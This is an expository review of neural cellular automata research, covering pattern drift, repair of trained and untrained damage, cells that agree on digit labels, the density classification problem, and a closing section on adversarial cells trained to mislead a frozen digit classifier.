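Randomly skipping updates can calm oscillations on average while individual runs remain unpredictable. Consider a cell whose value flips between +1 and −1 at every update. If it randomly skips half its updates, its average value after one step is 0, as though the oscillation had vanished, but in any single run the cell still holds either +1 or −1. Zuo and colleagues analyzed the general case for a simple linear grid with one number per cell. They found that random skipping damps many oscillations in the average state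 but also adds random variation that can spread from cell to cell. In simulations of 25 diffusion settings with a clear outcome, a test based on the average alone wrongly classified four as stable, while their full criterion classified all 25 correctly. Trained NCAs are not linear, so this result doesn't predict how a lizard pattern behaves, but it is a reason not to judge stability from averages alone.

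### Measured remedies for drift

Pool training is the remedy with the best evidence, because Zuo and colleagues compared it with growth-only training over 4,096 steps and held the rest of the design constant.

In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, asynchronous updating, the random skipping of updates, mainly helped training to succeed, although researchers often credit it with making patterns stable. Once a model worked, turning random skipping on or off made little difference. At step 1,024, the switch changed the error by a median of 0.0011 for models trained with skipping and 0.0023 for those trained without it. A preplanned comparison found no clear evidence that switching in one direction did more harm than in the other.

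Asynchronous updating may also make NCAs less sensitive to the size of their time steps. According to *NoiseNCA* (2024), Niklasson and colleagues found in 2021 that NCAs whose cells all updated together behaved less consistently when the step size changed. Having cells skip updates at random reduced this problem, but the models still tended to depend on the step size used in training. A long run with the usual step size doesn't test this kind of stability.

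Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) tested repeated damage in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*. Their model is a close relative of the NCA, but its cells hold only zeros and ones and compute with logic gates. The target was a checkerboard on a 64 × 64 grid, and the program disabled a random 10 × 10 block at every step. A model trained with 60% of its cells updating at each step had consistently lower errors than one trained with all cells updating together. However, the test used random updates, so only the first model was running in the mode it had trained for. A checkerboard is also much easier to restore than a lizard, because each small patch looks like the others.

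A third remedy deals with patterns that are stable alone but break down next to each other. *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, 2025) describes how the outlines of neighboring geckos can fail and sprout tumor-like growths, which then start to form new geckos. Stovold added a seventeenth channel, the identity layer, and trained three models. The control could use the new channel in any way. The second model had to hold the value 1.0 there in every living cell, and the third had to copy its seed's value, which was 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0 in training. The control also had the extra channel, so additional storage alone can't explain any advantage of the other two.

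During training, every gecko grew alone. For the test, Stovold planted two seeds close together and ran them for 1,000 steps. He varied the distance between the seeds, their vertical positions and the delay before planting the second, which gave 560 pairs per model and 1,680 in all. He then compared each result with an ideal image of two intact geckos.

The control's errors varied much more than those of the other models at every distance except the largest, 18 cells, where the geckos seldom touched. At 9 and 12 cells, a randomly chosen pair from the control had a larger error than one from the fixed-value model about two-thirds of the time. At 6 cells, the difference between these two models was not statistically significant. A single identity value was enough for the improvement, so the model did not need different values to distinguish the geckos.

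This experiment is smaller than it looks, because all 1,680 pairs came from just three trained networks, one for each condition. Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos differed considerably when only the random seed changed, so some of the difference between Stovold's models could be due to chance in training. Testing several networks per condition would show how much.

Some of the geckos also moved, though their training didn't require it. In two examples from the copying model, the second gecko grew into the first one's space and shifted away, after about 175 steps of contact in one and 350 in the other. The fixed-value model did this less often. Stovold argues that a gecko that moves and keeps its shape is just as stable as one that stays put, but his error measure penalizes it for being in the wrong place. That penalty probably explains some of the copying model's higher errors at 9 cells.

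The copying model was less reliable when the seed's identity value was 0.0. Stovold tried all nine combinations of values at one position. In seven of them a gecko moved away from its neighbor, and in the other two the gecko with value 0.0 broke up. A larger set of runs confirmed that this value led to higher errors. He suspects that training packed too many attractors close together or that training the network to output zeros was a mistake. Empty cells also hold zero in the identity channel, so that channel doesn't distinguish a gecko with value 0.0 from the space around it.

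## Does learned repair work on damage the cells never met in training?

Damage training erases random circles, so refilling a random circle shows only that the rule can repair the damage it was trained on. Testing whether it can repair other damage requires a different kind of damage from that used in training. The table lists six possible changes, roughly in order of how far they depart from training.

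| Change | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New place | A circle over the tail instead of the head | Measured |
| Larger area | Half the pattern | Measured, mainly for textures and 3D shapes |
| New shape | A square hole | Animations after circle training, measurements without damage training |
| Noise in visible channels | Random numbers added to the colors | Measured, possibly with noise in the hidden channels too |
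| Corrupted hidden channels | The colors stay, the hidden values change | Measured where the damage hit the colors as well |
| Changed grid or neighborhood | Rotated perception filters | Animations of growth |

Training already includes circular damage all over the pattern, so changing only the location of the damage tests little that is new. Some locations still recover less well than others. Masumori and colleagues disturbed each cell of a damage-trained lizard in turn and measured the color error that remained nearby. The error tended to be larger where the cell's state values were large (a correlation of 0.64). A good average over random locations can therefore hide a few weak spots.

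### What the 2020 animations showed

The first evidence of untrained repair came in 2020 from a lizard pattern that regrew after large cuts, though its training had included no damage. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained two other patterns with the same settings, and these responded quite differently to the same cuts. The researchers thought some recovery was likely because pool training rewards rules that grow a pattern and keep it intact.

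The article shows these recoveries, and models trained on circular damage repairing rectangular cuts, in animations, but gives no error measurements or success rates for them. The animations show that such repair can happen, but not how reliably.

A rectangular hole is also less new to the cells than it looks to a viewer. Each cell perceives only a 3 × 3 block, and the edge of a circle on a pixel grid is made of short straight pieces and corners. Most cells around a rectangular hole therefore perceive arrangements of living and empty neighbors that also occur around circular holes.

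Rotating the perception filters is a bigger change. On a square grid, a rotated pixel overlaps several others, so the rotated lizard can't match the original cell by cell. The rule still grew the rotated lizard, which shows that growth tolerates a changed neighborhood, but this doesn't test repair.

In three dimensions, repair without damage training also depends on the target. In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, a tree regrew after being cut in half, while machines made of blocks did much worse. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) trained cells to predict the direction of missing parts after spherical or cubic damage. With the shape's class known, their accuracy was over 90%. The predictions could then guide the rebuilding of a shape from only a few cells, a more extreme case that never occurred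 in training.

### Measured repair without damage training

In *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata*, Milite, Caravagna and Sottoriva used six emojis to measure how well NCAs repair damage they weren't trained on. They trained a plain NCA with a pool but no damage and compared it with three models that behave more randomly. In the first, the Gaussian NCA, the network outputs the average and spread of a random change. In the second, a mixture, all cells share six update rules and a small selector network that turns a cell's current state into a probability for each rule. The cell draws one rule from these probabilities at every step. The third is a mixture that also feeds random numbers into the chosen rule.

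They damaged the grown emojis and measured the average squared error 100 steps later, running 50 random trials for each kind of damage. The table shows their results averaged over the six emojis.

| Damage | Plain NCA | Gaussian NCA | Mixture | Mixture with random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 block removed | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 10 × 10 block removed | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
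| Noise on 10% of pixels | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Noise on 25% of pixels | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 100 scattered pixels removed | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 500 scattered pixels removed | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

On average, both mixtures end with about half the plain NCA's error or less. They don't do better on every picture, though Milite and colleagues claim that mixtures vastly outperform the plain NCA in every scenario. For one emoji with noise on 10% of its pixels, the mixture's error was 0.071 and the plain NCA's was 0.049. The mixture also has six rule networks to the plain NCA's one, so its extra capacity may explain some of the advantage.

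They repeated the test on photographs 32 pixels wide and again reported that mixtures did better throughout. But on a picture of a bird with a 5 × 5 block removed, the plain NCA had an error of 0.005, against 0.007 and 0.016 for the two mixtures. On an airplane with 500 of its 1,024 pixels removed, the mixture without random input had an average error of 6.6, with a spread of 22.8. Colors between 0 and 1 can't produce an error that large, so in at least some runs the values must have grown far outside that range.

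The emoji results are also hard to interpret as measurements of repair, because they have no matching errors for undamaged patterns. A 5 × 5 block covers 25 of the 2,704 cells in the 52 × 52 grid, so even if removing it made all 25 pixels as wrong as possible, the average error would rise by only 25/2,704, or about 0.009. The plain NCA ended at 0.023. Most of this error must come from elsewhere, either because the picture was already inaccurate or because it got worse after the damage. Milite and colleagues' plots suggest that at least some of it developed after the damage. The mixtures' errors rose before falling again, while the plain NCA's could keep rising. The test therefore measures the stability of the whole pattern as well as the repair of the hole.

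Repair also depends on how the missing pixels are arranged. Deleting a 10 × 10 block left the mixture with nearly twice as much error as deleting 100 scattered pixels. A scattered gap usually has living cells on every side, while the middle of a block is several cells from the nearest living cell.

Milite and colleagues conclude that localized damage is easier to repair than noise spread across the picture, but scattered deletions are also spread out and did comparatively little harm. The states that damaged cells are left in may matter more than how widely the damage is spread. Deleted cells resemble the empty space that a pattern grows into, whereas noise can create states that never occur during growth. Which damage is worse also depends on the picture. Noise on 10% of the pixels left the plain NCA with a larger error than 500 deletions for two emojis, and a smaller one for the other four.

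### Testing the damage used in training

The recovery scores that Spitznagel and Keuper report come from a simple formula. If m is the distance from the target, then

recovery = (m_final − m_damaged) / (m_before − m_damaged) × 100%

For the model with fixed Sobel filters, the 84.92% score implies that the damage raised the distance from 0.124 to about 0.26, before recovery lowered it to 0.144.

Training also included the circular damage used in this test, so the scores of 58.74% to 98.32% measure how well the models learned that task, not whether they generalize to a new kind of damage. The same applies to what Spitznagel and Keuper call mutation, where the program switches the target emoji at step 149 without changing the cells' states, because training included such switches among the same five emojis.

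With each of the six kinds of perception, the cells recovered better from mutation than from damage, scoring 93.64% to 99.64% after mutation. The difference was largest for the learned 3 × 3 filters, which scored 58.74% after damage and 95.75% after mutation. Mutation is probably easier because it kills no cells and the program gives every cell the new target at once. After damage, new cells have to grow inward from the edge of the hole.

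Spitznagel and Keuper also tested two ordinary networks that produce the whole picture in one pass, a U-Net and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by competing with a second network that judges its pictures. The U-Net and GAN each had about 25,000 parameters and scored 100% on damage. The U-Net's final distance was 0.064 and the GAN's was 0.037, against 0.128 for an NCA with 23,000 parameters. Unlike the NCA, the other two don't have to maintain a pattern between steps, so the comparison isn't direct, but it does show that an NCA isn't the obvious choice for someone who only wants a restored picture.

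For their most novel test of the emoji models, they trained with circles and then removed half the picture. They show examples but give no separate scores. The models with learned 3 × 3 filters recovered only partly, while those with combined 3 × 3 and spaced-out 5 × 5 filters rebuilt almost everything. For a lace-like texture with half its area removed, the same two designs scored 96.38% and 99.88%. Textures are an easier test because the loss compares general visual features and doesn't require each thread of the lace to be in a particular place.

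### How large a hole can a texture repair?

Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) show the effect of damage size most clearly in *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*. They trained a single NCA to produce several textures, using extra "genome" channels to select which one. During training, they replaced the cells' states with random values inside circles with a radius of 15 to 25 pixels. They then tested smaller and larger circles, damaging the texture at step 100 and measuring it at step 500.

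| Radius of damage (pixels) | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Difference in texture statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 0.224 | 1.385 |
| 15–25 (used in training) | 0.222 | 1.373 |
| 25–35 | 0.241 | 1.472 |
| 35–45 | 0.278 | 1.643 |
| 45–55 | 0.330 | 1.945 |

Lower values are better in both columns. The cells had no trouble with holes smaller than those in training, and results worsened gradually as the holes grew. Catrina and colleagues describe repair as robust up to about 35 pixels and unreliable beyond 45, where some textures settled into a degraded form. One of their examples of failure has a 35-pixel hole, so even that size isn't a safe limit.

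Some of the increase in perceptual distance comes from valid repairs that differ in detail from the original, such as a stripe in a slightly different place. The right-hand column, which compares visual features regardless of position, also rises by about 40% between the trained size and the largest, so the texture itself must be getting worse. It is less clear how much of the remaining distance comes from damage, because these textures can change over time without damage and the table has no row for undamaged textures run to the same step.

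Catrina and colleagues attribute the failures to cells having too little context, and delay may explain why they lack it. In a circle with a radius of 50 pixels, a signal from the edge needs at least 35 steps to reach the center by the quickest route, a diagonal. By then, the scrambled cells there may have started forming their own texture.

Without damage training, the multi-texture NCA often filled a hole with patches of the wrong textures. Catrina and colleagues say that an NCA trained on only one texture needs no damage training to repair itself. This makes sense, because it has learned no other texture that it could put in the hole.

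### Wider basin or familiar gap?

Mordvintsev and colleagues explain damage training as a way to widen the target's basin of attraction, so that more states lead back to the lizard. Masumori and colleagues suggest that it widens a basin that pool training has already created, but they didn't test this. A narrower explanation is that the rule has learned to continue the pattern wherever living cells border an empty area.

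The two explanations overlap, because a rule that fills gaps also enlarges the basin, but they differ on which states training adds to it. If training widens the basin in all directions, the lizard should also recover better from noise, misplaced cells and altered hidden channels. If the rule has only learned to fill gaps, the lizard should recover from empty holes of many sizes and shapes but recover little better from other kinds of damage.

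Recovery from rectangular cuts fits both gap-filling and a wider basin. The experiment by Zuo and colleagues favors gap-filling, since damage training greatly improved the repair of erased circles but didn't make the models better at shrinking small random disturbances. Those disturbances were tiny, though, and a state can return slowly from near the center of even a wide basin, so the result doesn't rule out a wider basin.

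Masumori and colleagues found evidence that repair involves cells beyond the edge of the wound. They erased a circle with a radius of 5 pixels from eight damage-trained lizards, then blocked every cell update with an average size of 0.01 or less outside a larger circle around the wound. Repair inside the wound was significantly worse until the larger circle reached a radius of 14 pixels, which covered about 74% of the living cells. If the cells at the edge could fill the hole by themselves, small updates farther away shouldn't matter. But these updates also help maintain an undamaged lizard, and blocking them in one would show how much of the harm is unrelated to repair.

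They also plotted the state of the whole grid and saw it jump away after each wound, then return over hundreds of steps to the region where it had been moving. This suggests an attractor but doesn't show how far its basin extends in other directions. A correct picture doesn't prove a full return either, since Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos sometimes settled into a second hidden mode after losing a circle of cells.

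After noise corrupted 25% of the pixels, the plain NCAs that Milite and colleagues tested sometimes failed in recognizable ways, repeatedly producing half a whale, a whale with extra eyes, or a small avocado without its seed. These malformed patterns could be separate attractors that the NCAs reached because the noise pushed them out of the correct basin. They could also be slow stages of recovery, since the pictures show the patterns only 100 steps after the damage.

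### An experiment to tell them apart

A direct test would compare pool-trained models with damage-trained models, using at least ten of each for several pictures. After each pattern settled, the researcher would replace the states of a patch of cells in one of four ways. Each explanation predicts where damage training should help.

| Replacement | If the basin is wider in all directions | If the rule fills familiar gaps |
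|---|---|---|
| Zeros in every channel | Helps | Helps |
| Random numbers in every channel | Helps | Little or no help |
| States copied from another part of the pattern | Helps | Little or no help |
| Original colors with scrambled hidden channels | Helps | Little or no help |

The copied states are especially informative because only the cells' surroundings are wrong. If the program puts part of the head in the middle of the tail, there is no hole to fill, and each copied cell has a state that is normal elsewhere in the lizard.

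The four replacements should change the grid's state by the same total amount, because otherwise random numbers might do more harm just by being larger. The researcher would increase this amount until only half the runs recovered, which would give a rough distance to the edge of the basin in each direction. They would also run an undamaged copy of every pattern with the same random skips to identify errors caused by ordinary drift. Each run should last at least 1,000 steps so that slow recovery isn't counted as failure. The researcher would check the hidden channels as well as the picture.

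If damage training raised the limit only for zeros, that would support the gap-filling explanation. If it raised the limit by similar amounts for all four replacements, that would support the wider-basin explanation. If the gains were uneven, the basin would be wider in some directions than others, and designers could add the missing kinds of damage to training.

### Returning to a target and solving a new problem

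An NCA that passed all these tests would still return to a pattern that someone chose during training. Rebuilding a shape from a few cells is a large repair, but the finished shape isn't new. When Spitznagel and Keuper switched the target, the cells changed from one of five trained emojis to another. Likewise, an NCA that can grow several digits has several targets.

A new problem would require an outcome that training never specified. For example, a lizard on a grid too narrow for its body might have to become smaller while keeping its proportions. The original rule was trained to produce only one size, so filling holes perfectly would be no evidence that it could do this.

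Repair can also fail when the missing information exists only in the cells' states, as it might in an NCA partway through a maze. Catrina and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they joined two textures in one grid. The surrounding cells restored the boundary after a small injury across it, but after a large one, both textures could grow back with the boundary in a different place. The rule could produce either texture but did not store the boundary's position.

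## How do cells agree on what they jointly form?

When an NCA grows a lizard, the designer has chosen the shape in advance. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) followed the lizard work with a task in which the cells already form a digit and have to identify it. The motivation was again biological. When surgeons grafted a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turned into a limb, the appendage that belongs there, so groups of cells must have some way of registering what they form.

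### A label from every cell

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. A cell is alive if its pixel is brighter than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only living cells update. Dead cells pass nothing on, so signals have to travel along the strokes of the digit.

Each cell has 20 channels. One holds the brightness of its pixel, which the rule cannot change. The rule can change the other 19, which are nine hidden channels for communication and ten label channels, one for each digit. A cell's label is the digit whose channel has the highest value. As in the lizard model, cells can distinguish directions, which they need here because an upside-down 6 is a 9. The rule has fewer than 25,000 parameters and uses learned 3 × 3 filters, which worked better here than fixed Sobel filters.

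Randazzo and colleagues used pool training with runs of 20 steps, but swapped digits instead of erasing circles. If a 3 becomes an 8, cells in both shapes keep their states, so at first they still have the label 3. Cells only in the 3 lose their states, and cells only in the 8 come alive. Without such swaps, cells could pass one wave of signals from the edge of the digit inward and back out, settle on a label and stop responding to later changes. The swaps favor rules whose cells keep responding to their neighbors.

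A 20-step run is too short for a signal to travel the length of a long, winding stroke, but the pool lets a later run continue from where an earlier one stopped. The method has also worked in hardware. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, physical blocks identified the shapes they formed, including a guitar and a boat.

### Accuracy per cell and total agreement

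The first model labeled most cells correctly, but in many digits a few cells had a different label from the rest, and some kept flickering between two labels. These cells barely lower accuracy per cell, the average share of cells with the correct label. Randazzo and colleagues therefore also measured total agreement, the share of test runs in which every cell has the same label.

Suppose a test has 20 digits of 100 cells each, and 100 of the 2,000 cells are wrong. The accuracy is 95% regardless of where the wrong cells are, but total agreement can range from 0% to 100%.

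| Where the 100 wrong cells are | Accuracy per cell | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in each of the 20 digits | 95% | 0% |
| 20 in each of 5 digits | 95% | 75% |
| All in one digit, with the same wrong label | 95% | 100% |

The last row shows why total agreement is not enough either: cells that all give the same wrong label agree perfectly.

Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because a few MNIST digits consist of separate pieces, such as a 5 whose top stroke doesn't touch the rest. No signal can cross the gap, so the cells in the top stroke have to label the digit from that stroke's shape alone. Randazzo and colleagues kept these digits in the test.

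### Why the loss function matters

The first model's total agreement peaked at 77.9% and then fell to 66.2% by step 200. Randazzo and colleagues traced the decline to their loss function, cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for training classifiers. They compared it with the squared error used for growing pictures. In a third version, they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every update.

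| Training | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at step 200 | Highest total agreement | Total agreement at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.2% (step 80) | 95.3% | 77.9% (step 80) | 66.2% |
| Squared error | 95.0% (step 95) | 94.7% | 85.5% (step 175) | 85.2% |
| Squared error and noise | 95.4% (step 65) | 95.3% | 88.2% (step 190) | 88.1% |

At step 200, the first and third models have the same accuracy, but their total agreement differs by 22 percentage points. At least part of this gain must come from cells agreeing on correct labels. With 4.7% of labels wrong, at most 4.7% of digits can be unanimously wrong, if every digit counts equally in the average. So at least 83.4% of digits are unanimous and correct in the third model, compared with at most 66.2% in the first.

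To compute cross-entropy, the training program converts a cell's ten label values z₁ to z₁₀ into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability:

loss = −ln( e^(z_correct) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₀)) )

Raising a cell's value for the correct label always lowers the cross-entropy loss if the other values stay fixed. With the nine wrong labels at 0, raising the correct one from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from about 0.06 to 0.0004, and raising it to 20 reduces it further. When a digit comes back from the pool with every label already correct, larger values for those labels can therefore still lower the loss. Adding 100 to all ten of a cell's values leaves the loss unchanged, so two neighboring cells can give the same label with very different numbers.

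Squared error is lowest when the correct channel is at 1 and the other nine are at 0. Growth beyond 1 increases the error, so a correct channel at 5 would add (5 − 1)² = 16.

Randazzo and colleagues believe that, under cross-entropy, the growing label values keep the updates from shrinking to zero, so neighboring cells keep exchanging changing signals after they agree, and the hidden channels grow too. Their measurements fit this account. With cross-entropy, the average size of the cells' states rose throughout the run while the updates stayed about the same size. With squared error, the states leveled off and the updates quickly became small.

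Randazzo and colleagues offer this explanation as a theory, and their experiment doesn't test its parts separately. Squared error both limits the values and gives all cells the same scale, so either change could be responsible. Training with cross-entropy plus a penalty for large values would help separate the two effects. The researchers also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the 3-point gain from adding noise could be due to chance.

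A more recent comparison can't settle the question because it doesn't report total agreement. Spitznagel and Keuper trained digit classifiers with squared error and with cross-entropy, and swapped the digit at step 150. Just before the swap, accuracy per cell was 97.0% with squared error and 97.8% with cross-entropy. At step 449, it was 96.4% with both. The original models were also about equally accurate with the two losses, but differed greatly in agreement. To get a single answer for each image, Spitznagel and Keuper average every label channel over the whole grid. The average is practical for a user who wants one answer, but no cell has access to it.

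Squared error alone doesn't keep labels stable. Spitznagel and Keuper also used it to train classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Without pool training, the accuracy of a model with 3 × 3 filters fell from about 44% to 8% by step 300, slightly worse than guessing. With pool training, the same design rose from 41% to 46%.

### Shapes with no correct label

Randazzo and colleagues also drew "chimeric digits", shapes that combine two digits. In a mix of 3 and 5, the label 3 mostly won. In a mix of 8 and 9, the labels oscillated, with parts of each digit classified correctly. A mix of 6 and 9 also oscillated, but the cells in the 6 gave the label 4. Some unusually written 1s and 9s also made the cells switch between two labels, although these shapes have a correct label.

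A blog post by co-author Sam Greydanus compares the cells' response to a shape between a 4 and a 2 to an election, with "swing states" where the label keeps changing. He considers this a fairly graceful way to fail on a shape so unlike the training data. An ordinary single-pass image classifier gives one fixed answer, whereas here a user can see where the cells disagree. But cells can also agree on a wrong label, so a user can't rely on disagreement to reveal every error.

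Training never included chimeric digits, and the loss always required one label for the whole shape. The cells had no label for "two digits" or "unclear". Randazzo and colleagues describe the oscillations as attractors, but they base this on animations and did not test whether the same oscillation returned after the cells were disturbed.

### Density classification

In a much older task, density classification, the cells of a ring must agree on a single bit. Each cell starts with a 0 or a 1, and the number of cells is odd to prevent a tie. Every cell must end with the value that most cells started with. The same local rule has to work on rings of any size.

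Copying the local majority does not work. Consider a ring of nine cells that each take the majority value of themselves and their two neighbors:

1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0

Every cell has at least one neighbor with the same value, so no cell changes. The ring stays divided, even though 1s outnumber 0s by five to four.

Packard proposed the density classification task in 1988 as a challenge for genetic algorithms, according to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (Fatès, Marcovici and Taati, 2016). *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* reports that the evolved rules typically classified about 80% of all starting patterns correctly, no better than a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed by hand. In 1995, Land and Belew proved that no two-state cellular automaton can classify every starting pattern correctly.

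*Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof by contradiction that no perfect rule exists. Suppose one does, and that one step of it increases the number of 1s on some ring, for example from three to four on a ring of five cells. A larger ring made of 100 copies of the original five-cell pattern followed by 101 0s has 300 1s and 301 0s, so the correct answer is 0.

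Cells inside the row of copies have the same neighbors as they would in the small ring, so each copy gains a 1, and after one step about 400 of the large ring's 601 cells hold a 1. Only a few cells at the two ends of the row can behave differently, and adding more copies makes their share of the ring as small as needed. A two-state cell stores only its current bit, so the ring is now in exactly the same state as a new ring that starts with a majority of 1s. The perfect rule must turn that ring into all 1s, which is the wrong answer for the large ring's starting state.

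A similar construction rules out any step that reduces the number of 1s. A perfect rule could therefore never change the number of 1s, but it has to change that number to make all the cells equal. The argument extends to grids of any dimension and to rules that use random numbers, where even a small chance of changing the number of 1s creates a chance of a wrong answer.

### Which conditions make the task impossible?

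The proof assumes a single local rule and two-state cells, and changing such conditions can make the task solvable. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* uses two rules in sequence. In the traffic rule, each 1 moves one place to the right if that place holds a 0, like a car moving into a gap. This keeps the number of 1s constant and spreads them out. After enough steps, the nine-cell ring above looks like this, apart from a possible rotation:

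1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1

The first and last cells are neighbors on the ring, so the only two equal neighbors are both 1s. If the cells switch to the majority rule, this pair grows by one cell on each side at every step until the whole ring holds 1s. The method always works, but all cells have to switch rules after the spreading is complete. Spreading can take about half as many steps as the ring has cells, so the cells need a shared clock and an upper limit on the ring's size.

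Alternatively, each cell can pick a rule at random at every step, usually the traffic rule and occasionally the majority rule. Fatès and colleagues explain that on a ring, using the majority rule less often reduces the chance of a wrong answer to any desired level above zero, but agreement then takes longer. They left open whether any random rule could do the same on a two-dimensional grid.

Other solutions change what a cell can store or read. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) gives cells additional states and updates them one after another. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (Balbi, Perrot and colleagues, 2026) keeps two states and the majority rule but changes the connections. In one of its networks, a single cell reads all the others, computes the majority and passes the result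 along a chain. In another, each cell reads all but two of the network's cells. Balbi and colleagues don't know whether any solution can limit the number of cells each cell reads as the network grows.

Agreeing on the more common starting value can be easier on an infinite grid than on a finite one. Bušić and colleagues studied infinite grids where each cell starts as 1 with the same probability. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four direct neighbors, a 2 × 2 block of 1s surrounded by 0s never disappears, because each of its cells has two neighbors in the block. With Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, the cell above and the cell to the right. Every finite island of the rarer value then disappears, and each cell eventually settles on the more common value.

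NCA cells don't meet the conditions of the impossibility proof, because their hidden channels can store information about how the run began. Two rings with the same bits can then be in different states, so the proof can't treat a ring in the middle of a run as a new one. The theorem doesn't show that an NCA must make errors on this task, but it also doesn't provide a rule that avoids them.

### Cells with mismatched message codes

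In these tasks, a signal means the same thing to every cell. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (Singh, 2026) tests what happens when a signal means different things to different cells. The task is density classification on a ring of 50 cells with eight channels each. One channel holds the cell's vote, which starts at +3 for a 1 and −3 for a 0. The other seven are hidden and start at zero.

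A minority of 30%, or 15 adjacent cells, uses a different code from the other 35. When a cell reads a neighbor with a different code, the program transforms the neighbor's hidden channels with the matrix

T(d) = (1 − d) · I + d · M

Here, I leaves the channels unchanged, M puts them in a fixed random order, and d is the distance between the codes, from 0 to 1. Suppose M swaps two channels that hold 0.8 and 0.2. A foreign cell reads 0.8 and 0.2 at d = 0, 0.65 and 0.35 at d = 0.25, and 0.2 and 0.8 at d = 1. The program also reverses the sign of a foreign neighbor's vote. Otherwise, cells could read one another's votes, and shuffling the hidden channels would hardly matter.

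A smaller d can lose more information than a larger one. In this example, a foreign cell reads both channels as 0.5 at d = 0.5, so the reading doesn't show which channel had the higher value. At d = 1, the values are reordered but no information is lost. Singh describes the sign reversal separately from T(d), so it is unclear whether the reversal grows with d. If it applies in full at every distance above zero, d measures only part of the mismatch.

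Singh trained a model with a single code and then tested it with mismatched ones. As the distance between the codes grew, the cells took longer to reach consensus (defined as at least 95% of them sharing a vote). This delay grew faster at larger distances, while accuracy declined slightly. The two groups' final votes moved apart a little but did not split into opposing camps. In rings of 20 to 120 cells with a 25% minority and d = 0.8, the mismatch caused longer delays in larger rings. The same patterns appeared on a two-dimensional grid, where pockets of disagreement remained at the edge of the minority block.

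The ring's layout helps explain why the effects are modest. A block of adjacent cells has only two ends, and at each end one cell on either side of the boundary reads a foreign neighbor, so only four cells read foreign messages however large the minority is. This may be why Singh found no clear effect when he varied the size of the minority. The four cells still matter because everything the two groups exchange has to pass through them.

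Singh trained a second model on mixed codes, drawing the distance at random between 0 and 1 and the minority's share between 0% and 50%. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat as the distance increased, while the single-code model's declined. Singh calls the difference modest but clear, based on five independently trained models per condition.

Singh's comparison shows that training on a known mismatch helps cells handle that mismatch, much as training on erased circles helps a lizard pattern repair circular damage. He concludes that training on varied codes prepares cells for mismatches absent from training, but the comparison doesn't show this because both models used the same fixed shuffle, M. The mixed-code model had trained with that shuffle over the whole range of distances used in the test, while the single-code model had trained without any shuffle. To test for a more general ability, Singh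 would have to train on some shuffles and test on others.

Singh also trained both models with a form of cross-entropy loss on the last 10 steps of each run. If Randazzo and colleagues are right about that loss, agreement between Singh's cells might weaken in longer runs.

### What a consensus protocol guarantees

Computer scientists study a similar problem in which several machines have to agree on a value, such as the order of entries in a shared database. Like the cells of an NCA, each machine has access only to its own state and the messages it receives. But a consensus protocol normally comes with a proof that, under stated conditions such as a limit on how many machines fail, every working machine eventually decides on the same value, and that this value is one that some machine proposed.

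No such proof exists for the trained digit classifier. Its 88.1% total agreement was measured on one test set, and its cells may never settle when the digit is chimeric. A cell also can't tell when the whole group agrees. If a digit is part 8 and part 9, a cell in the middle of the 8 may see only neighbors labeled 8 while cells farther away are labeled 9.

A final decision would be a fault in the digit task, because the cells have to change their labels when someone changes the digit. They therefore have to keep responding to their neighbors' signals, including misleading ones. The agreement rates above were all measured in groups where every cell ran the trained rule. Researchers have since used the digit model to test how far a few hostile cells can change the outcome.

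## What happens when some cells follow a different rule?

Training an NCA normally assumes that every cell will run the same rule. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*. They placed cells with a new rule among cells running an already trained one, and trained only the new rule to change what the whole group did. They had parasites in mind, such as viruses that take over a cell's machinery and bacteria that alter how an animal's body regenerates.

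### Training a rule to mislead its neighbors

The experiment begins with the trained digit classifier, whose parameters the researchers froze. The cells that run it are the host cells. The others, the adversarial cells, run a second network with the same architecture, whose parameters start at random values. Leaving out random skips, the two kinds of cell update as follows:

host cell: s(t+1) = s(t) + h(p(t))

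adversarial cell: s(t+1) = s(t) + g(p(t), φ)

As before, s is the cell's state and p is what it perceives, while h is the frozen rule and g is the new one. Training changes only φ, the parameters of the new rule. An adversarial cell can directly change only its own channels, not a host's state or rule. Neighboring hosts read those channels as they read any other cell's.

Backpropagation through time still works because the error signal can pass through the hosts' frozen rule without changing that rule. The label of a host several cells away can therefore guide the training of the adversarial cells. Once training has found channel values that mislead that host, the hosts in between relay the misleading signal as they would a correct one.

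The attack uses every parameter of the host rule to compute the gradient, and the hosts can't adapt because their rule is frozen. The results therefore show what a fully informed attacker can do to an undefended group.

### One or two cells can relabel a digit

The adversarial cells were trained only to make the group label every digit an 8. They made up 10% of the cells during training, which took as few as 2,000 rounds, compared with roughly a hundred times as many for the classifier.

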